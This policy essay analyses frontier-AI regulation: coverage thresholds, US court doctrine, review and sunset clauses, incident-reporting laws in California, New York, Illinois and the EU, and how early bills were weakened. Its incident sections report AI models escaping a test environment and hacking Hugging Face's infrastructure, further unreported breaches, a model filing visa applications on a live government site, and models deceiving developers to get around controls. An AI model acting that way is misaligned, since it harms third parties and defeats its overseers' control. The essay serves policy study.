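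The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, also limits the state's AI office to recommending changes, but lets it write rules to carry out the law and consider additional reporting requirements. The office can therefore ask more of the developers the law already covers, but it has no clear power to add new ones. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* fixes the same thresholds and calls for recommendations from the state's emergency management agency starting in 2029.

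The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has the oddest of these designs because it lets the under secretary for AI security raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The under secretary must still consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower the threshold. A review at least every two years must determine "whether an increase is warranted". The under secretary could also raise the revenue and spending thresholds, which would release some developers from audits or from hiring a verifier. The bill requires thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, so a court might strike down an extreme increase. King wants the compute threshold to be adjustable in both directions.

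### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this problem by basing coverage on the company. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They argue that the group of frontier companies changes more slowly than the models do and is easier for legislators to follow.

They also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, if one can act on its own and the other knows about biological weapons. Banks face company-wide rules for a similar reason, since a failure in one part of a bank can suddenly make its other products risky.

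A company could try to escape a spending trigger by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this, because the law has long dealt with such tricks and there are few companies to watch. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. If training costs fall threefold a year, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost about $37 million in three years. A spending trigger would still cover the leading developers but miss many companies able to build that model.

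| Trigger | Main advantage | How a dangerous model could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | More efficient training, or more computation while answering |
| Revenue | Regulators can check it in company accounts | Its developer has few sales |
| Spending | Covers large developers before they have sales | A smaller company builds it cheaply |
| Tested capability | Closest to the danger itself | Nobody tests for the ability, or the test misses it |

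Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that capability triggers would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. King suggests adding capability triggers to the compute trigger, so that a model would also qualify by scoring high enough on any one of several official benchmarks. King's proposal would work better if the government ran the tests itself.

### What US courts allow

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a law that delegates rulemaking must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a law that lets the FCC set the charges that fund phone and internet subsidies, and declined to make the test stricter.

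Agencies have more trouble when they stretch an old power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the EPA could not use a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation away from coal. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a decision of great economic and political significance. As the economy comes to depend on AI, courts become more likely to treat an order against a leading developer as a major question, which makes a vaguely worded power harder to use. This supports securing powers over AI early and in explicit terms.

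The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* listed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising existing laws for overseeing AI. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this act did not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The ruling makes ambitious uses of the act riskier, even though the case did not involve AI.

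*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a 40-year-old rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, so an agency that reinterpreted "frontier model" to cover a new kind of system could easily lose in court. But the Court said that Congress may expressly let an agency define a term or fill in details. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. A statute that lets an agency lower a compute threshold, with criteria for doing so, would be much safer than one that leaves "frontier" undefined.

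Even a rule that survives its first lawsuits may face more. In *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), the Court held that the usual six-year limit for challenging a federal rule starts when the rule first harms the company that sues. A developer founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a threshold set in 2028. None of these rulings directly limits state agencies applying state law.

### Review dates and expiry dates

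*Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses "planned adaptation" for programs that revise their rules as knowledge improves and help produce that knowledge. US air-quality standards are a good example. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review them every five years, and the EPA runs a large research program on pollution. The EPA lowered the yearly limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic meter in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024, without a new law. But it often missed its deadlines and acted only after health groups or states sued. In November 2025, under a new administration, it asked a court to strike down its own 2024 limit.

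Someone therefore needs the right to sue when an agency misses a review of an AI threshold. The review should also be able to change the threshold without a legislative vote, which the three state laws don't allow.

A sunset clause goes further by helping whoever prefers the situation after the law expires, because they only have to block renewal. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 the ban's opponents got rid of it without having to pass anything. AI developers would have the same advantage if their regulator's powers expired, and they would probably have more influence by then.

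Sunset clauses don't always weaken a power. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to make developers report on their models, dates from the Korean War and depends on periodic renewal. Four of its seven original parts have lapsed, but Congress has kept renewing the rest and repeatedly widened the act's definition of national defense. The government itself wanted those powers, which may explain why they fared better than a limit on a private industry would.

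An expiry date can also work against developers. IAPP's *A View from DC* describes a House draft that would have limited preemption to three years. Developers that wanted to keep preemption longer would have had to go back to Congress, where supporters of regulation could demand something in return. A legislature could put expiry dates on the benefits it gives developers, such as preemption or limits on liability, and make the regulator's powers permanent.

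The EU uses a milder sunset clause. The Commission's power to amend the compute threshold lasts for five years from August 2024, but it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object, so deadlock leaves the power in place.

### A power that can only tighten

A statute could reverse the FRONTIER Act's design by setting a minimum level of coverage and letting the agency only extend it. The agency could then designate a particular developer, or lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, without new legislation. Any general relaxation would require a new law, so an agency head hostile to regulation could not raise the threshold.

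If a statute fixes the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and 200 ordinary models eventually exceed it, the agency would have no way to exempt the harmless ones. Pressure could then build until the legislature rewrote the whole law on the industry's terms. The law could relieve some of that pressure by letting the agency exempt individual models for a year at a time, with published reasons that others could challenge in court. But an agency hostile to regulation could grant too many exemptions.

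The other problem is that an agency can decline to use a power to tighten. To prevent this, the statute could make the threshold fall automatically, say to a third of its previous level every January, unless the agency published evidence that a smaller reduction was enough. Starting at 10^26 FLOP in 2027, the threshold would reach about 3.7×10^24 by 2030. A spending test could exempt universities and small companies, and the agency could still designate any that built something dangerous. The schedule might still prove too strict, as the Delaney clause did, but developers would then have to make a public case for relaxing it.

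## Reporting duties as the first power over AI developers

The frontier-AI laws that US states have passed so far mostly require developers to tell the government about their precautions and some of the things that go wrong. They rarely restrict what developers do. Some supporters see these duties as a first step toward further powers. Legislators can pass them fairly easily, because a report costs a developer far less than a refused license. Officials who read the reports learn how the companies work, and a record of accidents strengthens the case for more authority. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that the information can reveal new risks and help insurers price them. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than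 detailed rules can.

The lobbying model above suggests that reporting duties should last longer than licensing. Suppose escaping a reporting duty is worth a hundredth as much to the industry as escaping a license, and both are equally hard to undo. If both values double every year, lobbying against the reporting duty becomes worthwhile 6.6 years after lobbying against the license does. But a duty that costs developers so little may also do little to change their behavior.

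### Three American precedents

In 1869 Massachusetts created a board of railroad commissioners that could investigate, publish reports and recommend changes, but could order very little. Its leading member, Charles Francis Adams Jr., expected publicity to bring about the changes it could not order. After a collision at Revere killed 29 people in 1871, the board criticized the railroad's management and pressed companies to adopt better brakes and signals, which many did. In 1876 the legislature let the board supervise the railroads' accounts.

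Wisconsin instead tried direct control, setting maximum railroad rates by law in 1874, but the railroads got the limits repealed within two years. The Massachusetts board lasted decades longer, but the state did not give its regulator general power over rates until 1913. Adams had never wanted the board to have that power. In 1884, five years after leaving the board, he became president of the Union Pacific Railroad.

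The federal Bureau of Corporations is a better example of a foothold. Congress created it in 1903 to investigate large companies and let it demand documents and testimony, though the president decided what to publish. In 1906 the Bureau reported that Standard Oil had been getting secret discounts from railroads. The Justice Department sued the company that November, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, which took over the Bureau's staff and investigative powers and could also order companies to stop unfair practices.

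However, the Bureau sometimes got in the way of enforcement. U.S. Steel and International Harvester opened their books to it on the understanding that President Theodore Roosevelt would settle any problems privately. In 1907 Roosevelt held back a lawsuit against Harvester while the Bureau investigated, and the government did not sue until 1912, under his successor. In another case, a judge dismissed charges against meatpacking executives because they had given the Bureau information. An AI law that protected developers who reported their own accidents could create the same problem if the protection was too broad.

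The FTC has held the power to demand information for more than a century. In January 2024 it used that power to order OpenAI, Anthropic and three larger technology companies to explain their partnerships.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every year, factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. The law does not limit releases, but reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some of that fall probably came from other pollution laws and from changes in how factories estimated their releases. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the first set of data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it came out. Environmental groups also used the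 figures to argue for the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which listed 189 toxic air pollutants for federal control.

In December 2006 the EPA let many more factories use a short form that left out the amounts they released. For most chemicals, it raised the cutoff for using the form from 500 pounds of waste a year to 5,000. This saved the industry only about $6 million a year, so a government can weaken a reporting duty even when it is cheap to meet. Twelve states sued, and Congress restored the old rule in March 2009 through a spending act. Public access to the data probably helped, because states and people living near factories could see what they were losing. Most AI incident reports are confidential, so few outsiders would notice if they became less informative.

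### The reporting order of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring AI developers to report to the federal government. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defense, rather than waiting for Congress to pass a new law. The requirement covered any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protection of the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

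The Commerce Department was collecting information by early 2024. That September it proposed, but never finalized, a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports from an estimated 15 companies at most. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The statutory power survived, but the administration stopped using it for this purpose.

A final rule would have been harder to undo, but Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majority, and Republicans controlled both houses in 2025. The reports were confidential, so the public knew little about what it lost when the reporting stopped.

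### The duties now in law

The reporting duties now in force come from legislation, not executive orders. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three state laws. The EU's duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act.

| Law | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report | Main way to learn more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 10^26 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Attorney general's general powers |
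| New York | 10^26 | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Further reporting rules |
| Illinois | 10^26 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU | 10^25 | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office | Demands for documents and tests of the model |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also require large developers to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

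California requires very little detail in incident reports. A developer must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. The EU code expects much more, including the chain of events and an analysis of the cause. California keeps the reports secret and will publish only a yearly summary that does not identify companies.

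### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains why in its recommended amendments to the California law. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

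- Someone gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about, which means harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The incident caused no physical injury or enormous damage, so only the fourth category could cover it. But a developer can't be sure whether an episode of deception has materially increased catastrophic risk, so a company that prefers not to report can easily argue for staying silent. It is also unclear whether the main model involved was trained with enough compute for the law to apply.

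OpenAI notified the EU, but it may not have had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems. The most relevant part of the definition covers serious harm to property, which probably means physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines extend the reporting duty to serious cybersecurity breaches but don't bind companies or courts.

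The other difficulty was that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the main model in the incident was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, and OpenAI released it on July 9, during the incident. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident within the Act. An incident involving only internal models might fall outside it.

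Other incidents went unreported. Herbosch writes that OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face incident, other developers found similar incidents of their own that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

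A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. According to the California attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. A strict reporting deadline that runs from discovery could even discourage a company from looking hard for incidents.

This weakens the foothold argument, at least for California. Cal OES can build expertise from the reports it receives, but under such a narrow definition it may receive hardly any.

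### Amending the California law

LawAI's most important proposal is to make developers report observable events whether or not anyone gets hurt. A model that got around its developer's controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own would qualify, as would the theft of unreleased weights. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting such events. The other proposals would:

- let Cal OES add new kinds of incident without legislation;
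- cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold;
- require reports of near misses and of anything else the developer considers important to public safety;
- let Cal OES compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate, and publish findings;
- make developers preserve evidence for five years;
- replace the summaries of internal risks with fuller quarterly reports, with an update within 24 hours if a risk rises substantially;
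- let Cal OES warn other developers confidentially about a shared weakness.

The research group GovAI reached similar conclusions in September. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents, follow-up checks that developers have fixed the cause, and trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. These arrangements could bring in more reports, but the meatpackers' case shows why a legislature should limit them. For example, the legislature could promise not to punish a late or embarrassing report while leaving the company liable for the accident itself.

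Broader reporting duties might face a free-speech challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A duty to report a break-in should be easier to defend because it covers facts rather than a company's views on a controversial subject.

Political support for stronger reporting grew quickly after the incident. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. On September 18 Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told state agencies to recommend changes by November 16, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covered the recent cases of lost control. The order also asked them to consider a "kill switch"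 for frontier models and independent verifiers stationed inside developers' labs.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the governor's office, set out the results on November 18. The report recommended wider incident reporting, state safety standards and independent testing. It also proposed letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

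None of this is law yet. On December 1, Newsom said four legislators had drafted bills and that he would issue another order the following week to help agencies prepare (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Newsom is about to leave office, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to build on the recommendations and put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" into law.

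A federal system could still displace California's reports. In October a new White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, after Anthropic revealed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process. California's law lets Cal OES accept federal rules or guidance in place of its own if they are substantially equivalent or stricter. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the federal rules don't have to require developers to send reports to California. A future Cal OES could therefore give up its own source of information without a legislative vote.

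### Does reporting take the place of control?

Critics worry that reporting duties reassure the public while leaving the government unable to act. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after their AI systems break out. Developers can also point to a reporting law when they argue against a licensing requirement, much as Roosevelt's informal deals delayed lawsuits.

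The 2026 record partly supports the critics. The public learned about the main incidents from companies' voluntary disclosures, outside researchers, the victims and government testers, and apparently not from California's mandatory reports. The political response is therefore better evidence for the value of publicity than for the value of the reporting duty. Companies that regret the reaction to a disclosure may also disclose less next time.

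The state also had to rely on older laws to respond. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its security. A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. In November, Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations, Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The court has not ruled on the allegations, but if they are true, a regulator that could only receive reports would have gotten even less information.

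Still, the law gave reformers an existing office to build on. After the incident, they could propose a new definition and new powers for that office, which is simpler than designing a whole regime. The Bureau of Corporations similarly gave the FTC trained staff and working methods. But Congress took 11 years to go from creating the Bureau to creating the FTC, and Massachusetts took 44 years to give its railroad regulator power over rates. If AI developers become indispensable within a few years, stronger powers that take a decade to follow will come too late.

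A legislature can avoid this delay by giving the office that receives reports some power to act on them from the start, as the EU has done. After a serious incident, the Commission can make a developer fix the problem or take the model off the market, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. A US state could start with a smaller power, such as letting the office suspend a model's internal use for ten days after a serious incident while the developer explains what went wrong. Even a short suspension would give the office practice at saying no to a developer, which it can't get from reading reports.

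## How the first AI laws changed under pressure

Some early AI bills went well beyond reporting requirements. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, and in 2025 New York's passed one banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster. Neither provision became law, but the reporting duties did.

### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

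State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. The bill required developers to be able to shut down a model, and every copy under their control, before they began training it. They also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, so the bill's drafters already expected that some models would be hard to switch off. The bill banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. It also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

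In August 2024, after criticism from Anthropic and others, Wiener weakened the bill by dropping a planned state agency for frontier models, the criminal penalties for lying to that agency, and most of the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security" even though smaller ones might become just as dangerous.

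Newsom commissioned an expert report, which in June 2025 recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation of models. Wiener then expanded another bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September. CSIS found that legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July but removed it from the final text. The law only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. It has no shutdown requirement, no ban on risky releases and no duties for cluster owners.

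The fines shrank too. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could cost a developer 10% of what it had spent on computing power to train the model, or $100 million if it had spent $1 billion. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost. The final text made one definition stricter by lowering the number of victims that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, but this mostly affects what developers must assess and report.

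SB 53 was a separate bill, so the differences partly reflect what Wiener thought Newsom would sign, not only what companies managed to remove.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act lost two provisions before the legislature passed it in June 2025. According to MultiState, Assemblymember Alex Bores's original bill required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. Bores's office said state labor law already provided most of the whistleblower protections.

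A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its text with California's law. She signed it in December 2025 after Bores agreed to a compromise, and signed the amendments in March 2026. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

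The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also exempted distilled models, small models trained to imitate larger ones. Bores kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the state gained an office that can write rules and charge developers for its costs. California's law gives no agency such broad power to write rules.

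According to MultiState, the release ban applied only to models that the developer itself had judged too dangerous, which made it weaker than it sounds. It still would have made releasing such a model illegal, whereas a developer that reaches the same judgment now only has to report it.

Illinois moved in the other direction in 2026 with SB 315, which makes outside audits compulsory from 2028. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that the audits will be rigorous. The law requires auditors to be competent and to follow "generally accepted" standards, but gives no agency explicit power to define either. Developers also choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding.

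| Provision | California: SB 1047 to SB 53 | New York: first bill to final law | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Kept | Kept | Included |
| Incident reports | Weakened (72 hours to 15 days) | Kept (72 hours) | Included |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept | Removed before passage | Included |
| Outside audits | Removed | Removed before passage | Included, from 2028 |
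| Ban on releasing risky models | Removed | Removed after passage | Absent |
| Ability to shut a model down | Removed | Never included | Absent |

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The European Parliament added some in June 2023. That November, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace them with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Two promising AI start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, lobbied against binding rules.

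Neither start-up was indispensable in 2023. Governments defended them because they hoped for an AI industry of their own, much as the Atomic Energy Commission was lenient towards reactors that nobody had built yet. Regulators can therefore come under pressure well before an economy depends on the technology.

The three governments mostly lost. The final Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. But the Act describes these duties broadly and leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code agree to outside evaluation, except when a model is similar to one already considered safe or when they can't find a qualified evaluator.

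In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for part of the law in its Digital Omnibus package. It would postpone the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission said companies could not comply properly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to make December 2027 and August 2028 fixed dates.

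The delay did not apply to the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

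### The gap between passing a law and applying it

Most of these changes came from bargaining before a bill became law, so they are weak evidence of how an established AI regulator would cope with pressure. The record also covers only about three years. But governments weakened three laws after passing them, each time before the provisions at issue took effect. New York rewrote the RAISE Act nine months before it was due to apply, and the EU agreed to postpone its high-risk rules three months before they were due to begin.

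The third case is Colorado, which in 2024 passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The state first postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law, and the federal government soon joined the suit. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC thought the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

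By contrast, SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, and California has not weakened it since. A law may be easiest to weaken before it applies, when no government office depends on it and companies have not yet paid to comply. The textile companies that stopped fighting cotton-dust limits had already paid to meet them. But legislators also tend to allow the most time for the most burdensome duties, which companies would fight hardest anyway. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations. Either way, Illinois's audit requirement will be vulnerable to weakening until it takes effect in 2028.

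### Attempts to displace state laws

A single federal statute could displace all state AI laws, so companies that dislike them would not have to campaign state by state to weaken them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with almost no federal rules in their place. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, after objections from state lawmakers, attorneys general and some Republicans (eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* describes the coalition).

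Supporters tried again that fall, seeking to add the plan to the annual defense bill. House members opposed the plan in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), and Congress left it out.

President Trump then acted alone, ordering the attorney general in December 2025 to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general's memo on the new unit, criticized "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

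An executive order can't displace a state law by itself. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department has to refer a law to the task force, which must then sue and persuade a court to block it. The Colorado case was apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law after the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it required companies to prevent unintentional discrimination. That argument would not work against a duty to report accidents.

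The administration also pressured legislators directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, proposed a frontier-AI bill in 2026 that died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator. By late November, no court had struck down a state AI law under the order, so its clearest effects had come through politicians who changed or dropped their own bills.

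In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In exchange, it offered federal rules on transparency, incident reporting and audits. Bullock considered these rules better than the states' because a federal agency could set minimum standards for developers' reports. He noted that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a very general account of its precautions. But he opposed the draft because he thought courts would probably read the ban on state laws too broadly.

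A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress on June 16 to reject the suspension. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, was narrower and would displace state rules only on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

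The letter may have helped, but so may many other objections. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor had all opposed the draft. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving it.

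The new bill was also worse for the states in that its preemption would never expire. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the preemption would begin at once, while the federal system of outside verifiers would take years to set up. Illinois could lose its audits long before verifiers were ready to replace them.

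Trahan's November update would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast notes that this raises the question of who decides whether a state law is stricter. For example, a law with a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident would be hard to classify.

### What campaign money can explain

AI companies and investors began to spend heavily on elections in the second half of 2025. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favors light regulation, started that August with more than $100 million in commitments, mostly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It later announced it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. Campaign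 Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts to the two sides combined.

Most of this money came too late to explain the first cuts. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 almost a year before Leading the Future existed, and New York's legislators had dropped the audits from the RAISE Act by June 2025. Ordinary lobbying is a more likely cause of both. OpenAI, Google and Meta told California's officials directly that they opposed SB 1047.

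The changes to the RAISE Act fit the timing better. In November 2025 the super PAC Leading the Future named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target, and Hochul demanded her changes the following month. But she also heard from companies directly and faced an election in 2026. There is no public evidence that the super PAC's money changed her mind. Illinois then passed the strictest of the three state laws during the most expensive AI campaign so far.

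Election results are a poor test of how much influence super PAC spending has, because a super PAC may back candidates who would have won anyway, and losses such as the one in South Carolina don't prove that it has no influence. A legislator who watched the campaign against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and no campaign filing would record that. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how legislators voted before and after super PACs spent money against colleagues in their state, but there have been so few votes on AI safety laws that this would probably take several more years of data.

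### Were the lost provisions unworkable?

A more favorable interpretation of this history is that legislators had to remove bad clauses to pass any law. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while bills closer to what leading developers already did became law. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found SB 1047 too burdensome, and EU legislators never considered a shutdown requirement.

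Some of the practical objections were sound. In 2024 the tests were immature, so it was unclear how a developer could show that a model posed no unreasonable risk. Outside audits also need qualified auditors. Even ARI, which wants much stricter rules, accepts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that an independent market for checking developers' safety does not yet exist, and proposes that the government do the checking at first.

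This explains some cuts better than others. Illinois adopted outside audits less than a year after California dropped them, so they were not impossible to pass. Cutting New York's fines did not make the law easier to follow. Legislators removed the release ban, but if the tests were too immature to support one, they could have postponed it or let an agency define the standard, as they did for other parts of these laws.

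The laws that passed also rely heavily on developers' own standards. ARI argues that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

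Some of what legislators gave up may return. In November 2026, California officials recommended an emergency power for the state to order AI models shut down. This would go further than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down but would not have let the state order it. The new power would work only if developers had that ability, which SB 1047 would have required them to build two years earlier, when far fewer businesses relied on their models.
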